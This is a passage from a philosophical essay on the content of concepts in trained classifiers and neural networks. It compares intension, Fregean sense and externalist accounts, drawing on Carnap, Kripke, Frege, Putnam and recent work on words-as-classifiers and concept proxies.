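| Red ball | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Blue box | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

"The red box" therefore picks out the red box, but the model's extension differs from Carnap's. If all three objects were green and scored 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 for "red", the first would still have a value of 0.50, the same as the red box in the table. The values estimate which object a speaker means, assuming the speaker means one of them, but not whether any of them is red. Applying a threshold to the original scores would come closer to an extension in Carnap's sense. Schlangen and colleagues call the correspondence with intensional semantics loose.

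The training data came from people's descriptions of regions in photographs. If someone had used a word to describe a region, that region was a positive example for the word. For each positive example, the program picked five negative examples at random from regions whose descriptions did not contain the word. A brown dog that people only called "the dog on the left" could therefore be a negative example for "brown". Schlangen and colleagues acknowledge that it is not generally correct to assume that a word doesn't apply to a region because no one used it there. The classifier estimates how likely people are to use the word for a region, which depends on what speakers find worth mentioning as well as on the region's colour.

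In one collection of photographs, the model chose the right region for 65 per cent of descriptions, against 73 per cent for an earlier neural network. In a collection with longer descriptions, the figures were 43 and 61 per cent. Multiplying scores works badly for phrases such as "the thing next to the woman with the blue shirt", because the thing need not be blue. Schlangen and colleagues left such phrases out of the training data.

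In *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, Kennington and Schlangen (2025) argue that the model could unify three approaches to meaning: formal logic, statistics about which words occur together, and connections between words and perception. In a small experiment, they trained a classifier for each word on images and combined its weights with the list of numbers that a small language model used for the same word. Multiplying the two lists raised the language model's score from 0.78 to 0.81 on a test of whether sentences have similar meanings, and from 0.49 to 0.56 on a test of inference. Adding them lowered the scores to 0.68 and 0.45. This is some evidence that the weights carry information useful for language, but it does not show that they are the words' intensions. Kennington and Schlangen also accept that training the words largely independently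 makes it hard to combine them into phrases in a principled way.

### The function and the rule that computes it

"The classifier is the intension" can mean that the intension is the function from inputs to outputs, or that it is the procedure that computes this function. Schlangen and colleagues' formula identifies the intension with a function. Kennington and Schlangen describe the same model's intension as the classifier's coefficients together with the act of applying them, which sounds more like a procedure. *Intension vs. extension*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, clearly treats the intension as the procedure. In its example, a network sorts photographs into cats and non-cats. The extension is whatever the network accepts, including some pictures that people would not call cat photos, and the intensional concept is the network itself, "its weights,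 propagation rules, and so on".

If we double both weights and the threshold in Larsson's classifier for "right", to 1.600, 0.020 and 0.180, every weighted sum doubles too, so the classifier gives the same answer for every possible position. On Arbital's account the intensional concept is now different, because the entry for the word contains different numbers, but on the account in terms of functions it is the same, because the function has not changed.

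In *Classification systems*, Noble, Larsson and Cooper describe a related division among researchers. Some treat a classifier's parameters as a representation of the word's meaning, while others, including the three of them, treat the classifier as a function from perceptual data to a number between 0 and 1. They also count the algorithm and the parameters as part of the meaning, so their account has elements of both readings. They say that classifiers make it possible to distinguish having the same intension from having the same extension. This is true on both readings if the extension covers only actual cases, since two classifiers can agree on all of those and differ on others. If two classifiers agree on every possible input, they can differ only in their procedures.

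Carnap's robot fits the reading of a concept as a function better than the reading of it as a procedure. For Carnap, the blueprint is evidence about which objects the robot would accept, and two robots with different blueprints would have the same intension for a word if they applied it under the same condition. Here, "intension" means the function and "rule" means the procedure.

### Appearances and worlds

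Even on that reading, a classifier is not yet an intension in the possible-worlds sense. Its input is a list of numbers, whereas the input of an intension is a whole possible world, and the output is the set of things in that world to which the concept applies. To get from one to the other we also need a function that gives the appearance of each object. Let a(o, w, v) be the pixels that a camera records from object o in world w under viewing conditions v, which include the angle and the light. If f is the classifier and the conditions are fixed, then

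I(w) = {o : f(a(o, w, v)) = "yes"}

is an intension. It depends on the camera and the conditions as well as on the classifier. A white wall under red light may belong to I(w) for a "red" classifier and drop out when the light changes, although the wall, the world and the weights are the same.

When a dog and a model of a dog produce the same pixels, the value of a is the same for both, so f must give them the same label. Training can't change this, because it changes only f. A better camera can separate some such pairs, but it gives the classifier a new input domain, and other pairs will still look alike. So the closest a classifier on pixels can come to the intension of "dog" is "looks like a dog to this camera under these conditions".

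In Larsson's game, the classifier's output mentions the object, as in "object 45 is on the right", but the classifier chooses between "right" and "not right" from the sensor reading alone. Larsson raises a similar concern about robots that apply classifiers to everything in view and then use ordinary logic on the resulting sets, because those sets contain the robot's own representations of a few observed things, not the objects in a world, as possible-worlds semantics assumes. In two of the three sets of descriptions that Schlangen and colleagues used, "left" and "right" were the most frequent words apart from articles and prepositions, and the classifiers received each region's position within the image. Cropping a photograph can therefore change a man's score for "left" even though the man has not changed.

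Carnap avoided much of this difficulty by considering only predicates for observable properties. "Blue" and "on the right" suit this approach well. "Water" is harder if some other liquid could share all of water's observable properties. That possibility led Hilary Putnam and others to look to a speaker's surroundings for what makes a use of the word correct.

### Rules without definitions

Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that ordinary concepts have dictionary-style definitions, which a classifier may seem to need if its concept is a rule. It is hard to name a feature shared by all games, including football, Go and Tetris, and by nothing else. He suggested that games are connected by overlapping similarities, like members of a family. Otsuka points out that if A resembles B in this way and B resembles C, A need not resemble C. Someone may resemble a paternal grandfather and a maternal grandmother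 who look nothing like each other.

Psychologists turned this idea into procedures. According to a prototype account, people compare a new object with a statistical average of past instances of each category. An exemplar account uses actual instances instead, such as a particular robin for the category of birds. Both need a measure of distance, and Otsuka gives a simple one, a weighted sum of the differences between two objects a and b on n features:

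d(a, b) = w₁|x₁(a) − x₁(b)| + … + w_n|x_n(a) − x_n(b)|

The weights set how much each feature matters. Two people of the same height but very different builds are close together if height has all the weight, and far apart if body mass does.

The two accounts can classify the same animal differently. Suppose the only feature is weight, the known cats weigh 3, 4 and 5 kg, and the known dogs weigh 6, 30 and 36 kg. The averages are 4 kg for cats and 24 kg for dogs. A new animal that weighs 7 kg is 3 kg from the cat average and 17 kg from the dog average, so the prototype rule classifies it as a cat. But the closest known animal is the 6 kg dog, so an exemplar rule that uses the closest instance classifies it as a dog. Each rule gives an answer for every possible weight, so it determines an intension without using a definition of "cat".

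In a sense, the prototype rule still supplies a necessary and sufficient condition, since it labels an animal "cat" exactly when the animal weighs less than 14 kg, halfway between the averages. Any function that labels every input supplies such a condition, even if it is only that the input gets the label "yes". Wittgenstein's point is that there may be no such condition that people could state in familiar terms and would accept as the word's meaning.

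Neural networks also rely on distances, but between patterns of internal activity. An image network typically turns a picture into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers just before its output, and this list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Training tends to place similar things close together, so a category forms a cluster. Otsuka notes that psychologists have to choose the relevant features in advance, whereas a network constructs its own features, which usually have no particular meaning. The classifiers of Schlangen and colleagues use 1,024 numbers from such a network and seven that describe the region's position and shape in the image. The rule for "brown" is a weighted sum of all 1,031 numbers, which someone could write down but no one could use as a definition of brown.

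Straight-line distance is not always a good guide to similarity. Otsuka's example is height and weight, which vary together, so people's measurements lie near a curve. Two points can then be close in a straight line but much further apart along the curve. A classifier's score also differs from closeness to a typical case. A simple classifier that uses weight, with the boundary at 14 kg, might give the score 1/(1 + e^−(14 − x)) for "cat". This score is higher for a 1 kg animal than for a 4 kg one, although 4 kg is the average for cats. The classifier gives the same labels as the prototype rule, but its score does not provide the prototype account's explanation of why people recognise typical members of a category more quickly.

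### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asks what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another. Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic replies that the correct answer is 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus, which is defined as follows:

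x quus y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past answers fit both functions. She may insist that she followed a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them all together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, so that it means something unusual for heaps of 57 or more.

The same question applies to a classifier. Suppose engineers train a network to label statements such as "12 + 30 = 42" as true or false. The network accepts numbers from 0 to 99 on the left, but both numbers are below 57 in every training statement. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 3,249 meet this condition. Plus and quus agree on these pairs and differ on all the other 6,751, so the training labels fit both. But the trained network's weights and threshold determine a label for "68 + 57 = 125" even if nobody ever enters that statement, so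 there is a fact about whether the network's outputs match plus, quus or neither.

Kripke considers a similar answer for people, that the woman means plus because she is disposed to answer 125. One of his objections is that people's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. This objection does not apply to the network within its input domain, where every statement has a label, but it applies outside that domain. The network cannot take 100 + 1 as input, so its labels fit both ordinary addition and a function that matches addition for numbers up to 99 and then gives 5.

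Kripke also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes. He argues that meaning addition by "plus" is supposed to determine what someone ought to answer, whereas a disposition determines only what they would answer. Suppose the network's labels agree with addition for nearly every statement, but it labels "68 + 83 = 141" true, although the sum is 151. It may be applying the concept of a true sum and getting one case wrong, or it may be correctly applying an odd concept that includes this statement. The weights explain the label equally well under both descriptions.

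He also argues that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on the program its designer intended it to follow. The designers' intentions identify a trained network's target concept, but they cannot so easily identify its learned concept, because nobody wrote the rule that the weights implement.

Someone who identifies the learned concept with the network's function can accept this result. The network then misapplies its own concept only when something such as a hardware fault makes the output differ from the one its weights determine. Calling a wolf a husky is an error only relative to the target concept. This position is consistent, but it removes much of the reason for saying the network has a concept of huskies at all, because an ordinary mistake about huskies becomes a correct application of some other concept.

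Carnap faces the same problem with Karl. He notes that Karl's answers may reflect a factual error, but sets such difficulties aside. If Karl calls a cow "Pferd" at dusk, the linguist has to decide whether Karl misjudged the animal or uses "Pferd" to mean "horse, or cow at dusk". Asking Karl to look again in daylight will help only if the linguist already assumes that Karl's answers in good light are better evidence of what he means. A defender of rules could similarly treat some of a network's outputs as noise around a simpler rule, but would need a reason beyond the outputs themselves for choosing that rule.

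### Equivalent rules with one intension

Even if we could settle which function is the correct one, an intension would not distinguish between rules that always agree. "Closer to 4 kg than to 24 kg" and "less than 14 kg" accept the same possible weights, so they have the same intension. Yet a vet could sort animals by the 14 kg limit without knowing that it lies halfway between two averages. If what someone understands is part of the concept, the intension does not capture all of it.

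Carnap recognised the problem in the case of belief, since a person may believe only one of two sentences with the same intension. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he therefore proposed a stricter relation for synonymy, called intensional isomorphism. Roughly, two expressions are isomorphic if they are built in the same way from parts with the same intensions. "Feature 1" and "(1 and 3) or (1 and not 3)" have the same intension but are not isomorphic, because only the second contains feature 3. Quigley also treats it as a familiar limitation that intensions merge necessarily equivalent propositions, and leaves the solution to other theories.

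If the concept is the rule rather than the function, then Larsson's classifier for "right" acquires a new concept when someone doubles its weights and threshold, even though the calculation has the same form and every answer stays the same. A defender of this view therefore has to explain why using feature 3 changes the concept but doubling the numbers does not.

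## The view that the concept is a sense

On the view that concepts are senses, "less than 14 kg" and "closer to 4 kg than to 24 kg" are different concepts, because they pick out the same possible animals in different ways. To apply this view to a trained classifier, we need to find something in the classifier that could count as a way of picking things out.

### Frege's test

Frege used the word "thought" for the sense of a whole sentence. Someone who didn't know that the morning star is the evening star could believe that the morning star is lit by the Sun but doubt that the evening star is. So "the morning star is lit by the Sun" and "the evening star is lit by the Sun" express different thoughts. Since the sentences differ only in the names, the names must differ in sense. In general, two expressions differ in sense if a rational thinker could accept a sentence containing one of them and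 doubt the same sentence with the other in its place.

The test also needs a condition for sameness. *Sense, reference, and computation* (Bentzen, 2020) describes Frege's principle that two sentences express the same thought if anyone who accepts either must immediately accept the other. Frege never explained how much reflection "immediately" allows. In a letter of 1906 he considered treating logically equivalent sentences as having the same sense, but Bentzen rejects this because any two true identities, such as "a = a" and "a = b", would then express the same thought. Elsewhere Frege was much stricter, and his clearest example of sameness only changes a letter, from x² − 4x to y² − 4y.

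The looseness matters for classifiers A and C from the three-feature example. A outputs "yes" when feature 1 is present, and C does so when "(1 and 3) or (1 and not 3)" is true. Most people need only a few seconds to work out that these conditions are equivalent, so the test has no clear result. The result is clearer for "(1 and 2) or 3" and "(1 or 3) and (2 or 3)", since a beginner in logic could accept that an input meets one condition and still wonder whether it meets the other.

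The philosopher Christopher Peacocke turned a version of the test into a definition. On his definition, two concepts are distinct if and only if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative content into a potentially informative one. "Every triangular figure is triangular" is uninformative, but "every triangular figure is trilateral" could be informative to someone, so these are two concepts. Peacocke's concepts are therefore what Frege called senses, not what he called concepts, but Peacocke regards this difference as purely terminological.

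### Abstract senses and mental representations

Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, compare Peacocke's view with the view that concepts are mental representations. Peacocke holds that concepts are abstract objects, like numbers, and would exist even if nobody thought of them. On the rival view, they are items in people's minds that make up beliefs and desires. One argument for mental representations is that they would explain how people can have so many different thoughts. With only ten choices for each word, there are 10^20 sentences of 20 words, about a billion times the number of neurons in a brain. People could understand that many sentences by using rules to combine a limited stock of representations.

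Frege objected that mental representations are private, whereas people who communicate must share meanings. Margolis and Laurence reply that he confused types with tokens. Two people who say "snow is white" produce two utterances, or tokens, of the same sentence type. Similarly, representations in two minds can be tokens of the same type.

A philosopher could accept both mental representations and abstract senses, and say that concepts are representations which we sort by the senses they express. Margolis and Laurence consider this position coherent but argue that the senses in it explain nothing. Senses are supposed to explain how someone can think of George Orwell and of Eric Blair without realising that they are the same man. On this account, the thinker grasps two senses. But abstract objects have no causes or effects, so grasping can't be a causal relation, and nobody has explained what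 other relation it could be.

Their other objection comes from Jerry Fodor. People can think of the number 2 as the only even prime or as the sum of one and one. If senses, like numbers, exist outside the mind, people should be able to think of a sense in several ways too, and could fail to realise that they were thinking of the same sense twice. Frege's problem would then return for senses themselves. To avoid this, Frege needs a mode of presentation that has "only one handle", and Fodor sees no reason to expect senses to be like that.

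A defender of senses could reply that senses only classify states of mind, the way numbers of kilograms classify animals by weight. A dog can weigh 20 kg without grasping the number 20. With this reply, the defender avoids the puzzle about grasping senses but concedes that whatever explains the thinker's behaviour is in the thinker.

Margolis and Laurence prefer to identify modes of presentation with properties of mental representations. One candidate is conceptual role, the part that a representation plays in inference and action. In Ned Block's example, believing "I am in danger of being run over" will make him jump, but believing "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" may not, if he thinks he is Napoleon. But conceptual role sometimes fails to distinguish two modes of presentation. Suppose Bob hears about a political writer called Noam Chomsky and then about a linguist of the same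 name, assumes they are two people, and later forgets everything except that each is a famous writer. His two representations now have the same role, yet he can still believe that the two Chomskys are different men. One can separate the representations by also considering their form, which is like a word's spelling and lets the mind recognise a representation when it recurs.

### Sense as a procedure

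The philosopher Michael Dummett suggested that the sense of a name might be related to its referent as a program is related to its execution. The sense would then be a procedure for finding the referent. Gareth Evans objected that little evidence shows Frege thought so, and distinguished a way of thinking about something from a method for determining what it is. Most logicians who took up the idea wanted an exact theory of sense more than an interpretation of Frege.

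Pavel Tichý was one of the earliest. In 1969 he used idealised computers to define words such as "and" and "every", as Materna describes in *On Tichý's Attempt to Explicate Sense in Terms of Turing Machines*. For words whose application depends on facts about the world, Tichý added an oracle, a source that the machine can consult for answers it cannot calculate. His later theory replaces machines with constructions, which are abstract procedures made up of smaller procedures. In *Can Concepts Be Defined in Terms of Sets?*, Duží and Materna (2010) use constructions to define concepts, and deliberately leave aside concepts in the psychologist's sense.

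Moschovakis, in *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value*, identifies the sense of a sentence with the algorithm that computes whether it is true. Take the sentence "either everyone admires someone, or somebody is asleep", said of a group of three people. The algorithm has these steps:

1. Carry out steps 2 and 4. Return "true" if either returns "true", and "false" if both return "false".
2. Carry out step 3 for each person. Return "true" if it returns "true" every time, and otherwise "false".
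3. For the given person, check each member of the group. Return "true" if the person admires at least one of them, and otherwise "false".
4. Check whether each person is asleep. Return "true" if at least one is, and otherwise "false".

There are at most nine facts about admiration and three about sleep to check. The numbered list is a program, which is a piece of text, and the algorithm is what the text defines. Moschovakis uses this distinction to explain translation. Greek has a word for two men whose wives are sisters. "Niarchos and Onassis married sisters" translates a Greek sentence that uses that word, because we check both sentences the same way. "Niarchos and Onassis were rivals" is also true and is closer to the Greek in grammar, but we check it differently.

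The theory can distinguish between mathematical truths, which an account based on possible worlds cannot do. Moschovakis's *A Logical Calculus of Meaning and Synonymy* gives the example of "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many prime numbers". The theory also gives a sense to sentences that have no truth value. The algorithm for "this sentence is false" runs itself and reverses the result, while the one for "this sentence is true" runs itself and returns the result unchanged. The algorithms are different even though neither ever finishes, so the two sentences have different senses.

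A procedure that checks every number would never finish, so Moschovakis allows idealised algorithms that no machine could complete. Bentzen, following Dummett and the logician Per Martin-Löf, keeps to programs that people can in principle carry out. If the sense of every sentence were such a program for finding its truth value, we would have a method for deciding every question in mathematics. Bentzen therefore gives up Frege's claim that sentences refer to truth values. On Bentzen's account, two expressions have the same sense if they have exactly the same computational behaviour. If we add by counting up one at a time, 2 + 2 takes two steps and 1 + 3 takes three, so the expressions differ in sense though both equal 4.

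A classifier of the kind described so far reaches a label after a fixed number of steps, so neither Moschovakis's idealisation nor Bentzen's restriction is needed. On both accounts, the formulas for A and C differ in sense, because evaluating C's formula involves checking feature 3 and evaluating A's does not.

This verdict doesn't always match Frege's test. Moschovakis shows that on his theory "φ and ψ" has the same sense as "ψ and φ", but "not not φ" has a more complex sense than "φ". A formula that reads "it is not the case that feature 1 is not present" would therefore differ in sense from A's. But someone who understands both could hardly accept one and doubt the other.

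### Finding the procedure in a network

A network has no formula written inside it. To compare A and C as networks, we can give them the same layout, with two hidden units and an output unit. Here f₁ and f₃ stand for features 1 and 3, and h₁ and h₂ stand for the hidden units, each of which is 1 when on and 0 when off.

| | Network A | Network C |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ is on when | f₁ − 0.5 > 0 | f₁ + f₃ − 1.5 > 0 |
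| h₂ is on when | −0.5 > 0 (never) | f₁ − f₃ − 0.5 > 0 |
| The label is "yes" when | h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 > 0 | h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 > 0 |

Each network does eight multiplications, including those by zero. Each of the two hidden units multiplies three features by weights, and the output unit multiplies the two hidden values by weights. If the algorithm is just "multiply, add and compare with zero", A and C carry out the same algorithm, and so does every other network with this layout, even one that always outputs "no". If the algorithm includes the exact numbers, changing A's constant from −0.5 to −0.4 gives A a new sense, although every hidden unit still turns on for the same inputs.

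A useful account of sense has to lie between these extremes. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, describes a similar range for computer programs. Two programs can count as equal if their behaviour is indistinguishable, or only if they also use the same resources, or only if their code is identical. Kavvos thinks the right choice depends on what one wants to study. Tichý's followers face the problem too. Duží says that constructions are slightly too fine-grained, and introduces a looser relation, procedural isomorphism, to group those that amount to the same procedure.

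For networks, a natural middle level is the set of internal features the network uses. In A, one hidden unit detects feature 1 and the other does nothing. In C, one detects "1 and 3" and the other detects "1 and not 3". Switching off h₁ shows that this difference is real, because A then never answers "yes", but C still answers "yes" to two of the four inputs that have feature 1.

Unlike the function on the original eight inputs, the internal features also explain why A and C can give different labels when the domain grows to include inputs with an unknown feature. Suppose feature 1 is present and feature 3 is unknown, so someone enters 0.5 for feature 3. A's label is still "yes", but both of C's hidden totals are 0, so neither unit turns on and C's label is "no".

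The answer is different if a concept's sense is its conceptual role. Suppose that a "yes" from network A or network C opens a gate and has no other effect. The label then has the same consequences in both networks, so A and C share a sense if sense depends only on what follows from applying the concept. They differ in sense only if the role also includes what leads to the label.

### Sharing senses between training runs

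People can share a sense, so networks should be able to share one too if they have any. But training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same examples usually end with different weights. Two different sets of weights can still be tokens of one type. If we exchange the two hidden units in C, the weights are in different places, but the network detects the same features and combines them in the same way. Ten different units in a hidden layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and it would be odd to count each ordering as a separate sense.

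If a classifier's concept is a sense, we need a way to tell which differences between classifiers are differences in sense. Suppose that two dog classifiers both use fur, ears and snouts, but one also gives a little weight to grass in the background. If every feature counts, they have different senses, and a little more training could change either one. If the grass doesn't count, someone has to explain why fur does. Fodor raised the same problem for the view that people's concepts are defined by their role in inference. He argued that there is no principled way to separate the inferences that belong to a concept from the rest, and that if all of them belong, no two people ever share a concept. Experiments can measure how much networks that give similar labels differ internally, but they cannot settle which of those differences are differences in sense.

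Poernomo (2026), in *A Type Theory of Sense*, proposes treating differences in sense as relative to a measuring instrument and its resolution. In a small demonstration, a language model continued the sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset." Poernomo took four continuations, two about a financial bank and two about a river bank, and used another model to measure the distances between them. Two continuations belong to the same group if a chain of steps connects them, with each step no longer than a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.40 all four are separate, at 0.60 they form two groups, one for each meaning of "bank", and at 0.70 they form a single group.

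Once someone has chosen an instrument, the proposal gives a definite answer, though it explicitly allows that other instruments may give different ones. The demonstration is limited as evidence about A and C. Financial banks and river banks are different things, so the two groups already differ in extension. The distances are also calculated from the finished text, whereas A and C produce the same labels and differ only internally.

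### Who takes Frege's test?

Frege's test requires a thinker who can accept one thought and doubt another. An image classifier has no ordinary beliefs, but we could try treating "yes" as acceptance and "no" as rejection. Suppose a network has one output for "triangular" and another for "trilateral", and for some picture it answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. If the concept behind each output applies to exactly the pictures that get the label, the two concepts differ in extension, and we don't need senses to tell them apart. If the outputs agree on every possible picture, no answer distinguishes the concepts. Labels alone therefore cannot reveal two concepts that share an extension but differ in sense.

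The test works for people because the claims they accept do not determine what their words apply to. Someone who denies that the evening star is illuminated by the Sun is still talking about Venus, but is wrong. A network could be in a similar position if something besides its labels, such as its training history, determined what its concepts apply to. Both outputs could then be about triangles, and one would be wrong about the picture.

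Another option is to attribute beliefs to the classifier from outside. Daniel Dennett holds that to have beliefs is to behave in a way that an interpreter can explain by attributing them. Margolis and Laurence object that the interpreter also has beliefs, which the theory then has to explain, and that behaviour fits too many interpretations. If John reaches for an apple and puts it back, he may have remembered his diet, or he may have thought of throwing the apple at a rival and lost his nerve. A classifier only labels inputs, so an interpreter has far less behaviour to interpret than in John's case. Language models are better candidates for the test because they can respond to both sentences in one of Frege's pairs.

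### Functional concept proxies

Someone who doubts that networks grasp senses still has to explain why their internal features are so useful. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that deep networks (those with many layers) develop stand-ins for concepts. Boge starts from an undemanding account of concepts that allows animals to have them. One example behind it is Alex, a parrot that learned to answer questions about whether objects, including ones new to it, were the same or different in colour, shape and other respects. On this account, having a concept of one colour requires at least a concept of a contrasting colour and concepts of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that can combine with the colours. Concepts must also be fairly stable but open to revision.

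A functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, is something that has the same causal role as a concept in every task in the set but lacks that role in at least one task outside it. The definition is permissive, and Boge accepts that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person" because its designers built one in. Deep networks are special because they develop their own proxies. Proxies are also coarser than senses. If the only task is to label the eight inputs, the hidden layers of A and C can both serve as proxies for the concept of feature 1.

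Boge draws on experiments in which changing a network's internal activity, or the information it receives, changes what it can do. Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures, found hidden units whose activity matched trees, and set those units to zero. The more of them they switched off, the fewer trees appeared. Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise simulated events that involved a new particle, then removed the information about the particle's mass from the data. In one of their two simulations, the network then did no better than guessing. Iten and colleagues trained a network to predict the movement of a pendulum through a layer of only three units. One unit came to track the damping and another the strength of the spring, although nobody had given the network either quantity. The third was barely active.

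These features serve some of the same functions as a physicist's concepts, but Boge argues that they lack the concepts' meaning. A physicist's concept of a particle's mass is connected to other concepts, such as particle, scattering and decay. The network that lost its ability without the mass information almost certainly had nothing corresponding to those other concepts. People can also enrich a concept by connecting it to others, as biology students do when they learn more about epigenetics. Boge doubts that a network can do this when it is trained only to reduce one fixed loss.

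Boge's main evidence of missing meaning is the picture generator's mistakes. Some of its pictures of bedrooms contained smudges of greyish violet. A person would not learn a connection in meaning between beds and smudges, but the network produced both, so Boge concludes that it had learned correlations between pixel patterns and had no concept of a bed. The argument is suggestive, but Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching off the units that caused such flaws. If the smudges can be removed without removing the beds, the connection may be only a fault in how the network draws bedrooms, and people can draw beds badly and still have a concept of a bed.

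Boge also discusses a network that labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice. The network was more confident in this label than it had been in "panda". Boge finds it contrived to explain the error by saying that the network has concepts unlike ours, and compares the network to a police officer who lets a wanted man pass because he is wearing a little make-up. Few people would explain the officer's mistake by saying that he has alien concepts. Boge regards such evidence as possibly weaker than the evidence from missing connections, and asks only for caution in attributing concepts. Attributing them might be much easier to defend for systems that combine several kinds of input, such as text and images.

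### Whether networks represent links between concepts

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) is more willing to say that networks learn something about meaning. Räz treats having a concept as having certain abilities, which does not require consciousness, mental states or abstract objects. A network has the extension of "cat" if the right patterns of activity occur for cats. To have the meaning, it must also represent some inferential relations, such as that cats are animals and usually have fur and four legs.

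Some evidence suggests that networks learn such relations without labels for them. A network that learns to sort animals may develop detectors for fur, heads and paws, which help it recognise both cats and dogs. Researchers found that a car detector in one image network combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Räz infers that networks learn information about meaning as well as extensions, but accepts that it is hard to establish exactly which concept a detector stands for.

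Boge anticipates this kind of argument and replies that much depends on whether the other concepts correspond to parts of the object. Wheels are visible parts of a car, so a network can connect the two by detecting that they appear together in pictures. The connection between mass and decay is more abstract, and so is the connection between cats and animals, since being an animal is not a part of a cat. The evidence from wheels and windows therefore supports Räz's claim much better for visible parts than for these more abstract relations.

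Even for visible parts, a classifier that uses one feature as evidence for another may not be making an inference it can revise. A cat classifier might rely heavily on fur and then receive a picture of a hairless cat. A person who learns that some cats have no fur can stop linking cats with fur and keep the concept of a cat. The classifier needs new training examples to drop the link, and if training changes many other weights, defenders of an account based on links have to say whether the classifier still has the old concept.

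## The view that training history and surroundings fix the concept

Externalists about meaning hold that what a person's word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the person's head, such as what they came across when they learned the word and how other people use it. Some philosophers now apply this idea to trained networks. On this view, a cat classifier that has learned to stop relying on fur may still have the concept it had before, because something other than its features and labels makes that concept a concept of cats.

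### Water, elms and Richard Feynman

In 1975 Hilary Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, his abbreviation for a chemical formula other than H₂O. Nobody can tell the two liquids apart by sight or taste. In 1750, before chemists knew what water was made of, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have the same experiences and are disposed to call the same things "water". Putnam argued that the man's word refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, because each learned it from local samples and uses it for whatever is the same liquid as those samples. If a traveller brought the man a glass of XYZ, he would call it water and be wrong.

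Other people can matter as much as surroundings in fixing a concept. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he held that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on other speakers who could tell them apart. Tyler Burge describes a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some wider condition that he calls "arthritis".

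Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. On his account, people first attach a name to someone, for example by pointing at a baby, and others then pass it on. Each new speaker has to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. A speaker who does meet it can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he is a famous physicist, which is true of many people. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* adapts the point to a woman called Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist and is told only that he was not born in the United States. This is false, but when she repeats it she is talking about Obama.

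Kripke extended the account to words for kinds. People could introduce "gold" as the word for the substance that all or almost all of certain items are made of. The word would still refer to gold even if the original sample included a few pieces of fool's gold.

Suppose that Twin Earth also has animals that look exactly like dogs but have a different ancestry and biology. Engineers on each planet train a classifier on photographs of the local animals. If the photographs match pixel for pixel and the classifiers start from the same random weights, the classifiers end up with the same weights. No account based only on inputs, outputs and internal workings can distinguish their concepts. An externalist can say that the classifier on Earth has a concept of dogs and the one on Twin Earth has a concept of twin-dogs.

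On this view, a network that takes pixels as input can also have a concept of dogs, and not merely of things that look like dogs to its camera. The concept would apply, in each possible world, to animals of the same kind as those in the training photographs. The network would therefore be wrong to label a replica "dog", even if the replica produced the same pixels as a real dog.

The drawback of this view is that a network's history affects which concept it has even when that history makes no difference to what the network does. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact copy of him by chance, and argued that the copy would have no thoughts, because it had never learned any words. Similarly, if somebody picked weights at random and happened to get those of a good dog classifier, the network would sort photographs well, but on a strict historical view it would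 have no concept of dogs.

### Anchoring a classifier to a property

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply externalism to an imaginary network, SmartCredit, that rates loan applicants. They compare researchers who look inside a network for the meaning of its outputs to people who examine the threads of a banknote to find out why it is valuable, when the note's value depends on what people do with it.

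Kripke's account, as it stands, does not fit SmartCredit. The network has never pointed at a risky borrower, and it does not intend to use "high risk" as its programmers do. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a more abstract pattern that people and networks could share, in which training takes the place of naming. They propose that SmartCredit's outputs are about high risk because people labelled the training cases as high or low risk, and a scoring function (a loss) rewarded the network for matching those labels.

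A network's later history can be stranger than a name's. If engineers in Oslo train a duck detector and email it to Austin, are the copy's outputs also about ducks? Are a detector's outputs about eiders if someone made it without any eider photographs, by using a description of an eider to alter the weights of a detector for another species? A cancer detector might keep adjusting itself after training until it often disagrees with its original labels. It might have become better at detecting cancer, found a medically more useful category, or drifted into tracking something of no interest. Cappelen and Dever think it quite plausible that many such questions have no answer yet, and that the answers will depend on how people come to use these systems.

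Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider a program that searches medical, weather and traffic records to explain falling lifespans. The program might sort cases by a factor that no human word covers. People could still coin a word and stipulate that its intension is the one the program sorts by.

### Whether language models inherit reference

People can also classify things by asking a language model, a network trained to continue text, whether a word such as "dog" applies to them. A model trained only on text has never received a picture of a dog. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to an octopus that listens in on people's conversations and learns to imitate their use of "coconut". They argued that the octopus would not know what the word means, because it cannot connect the word to anything on land.

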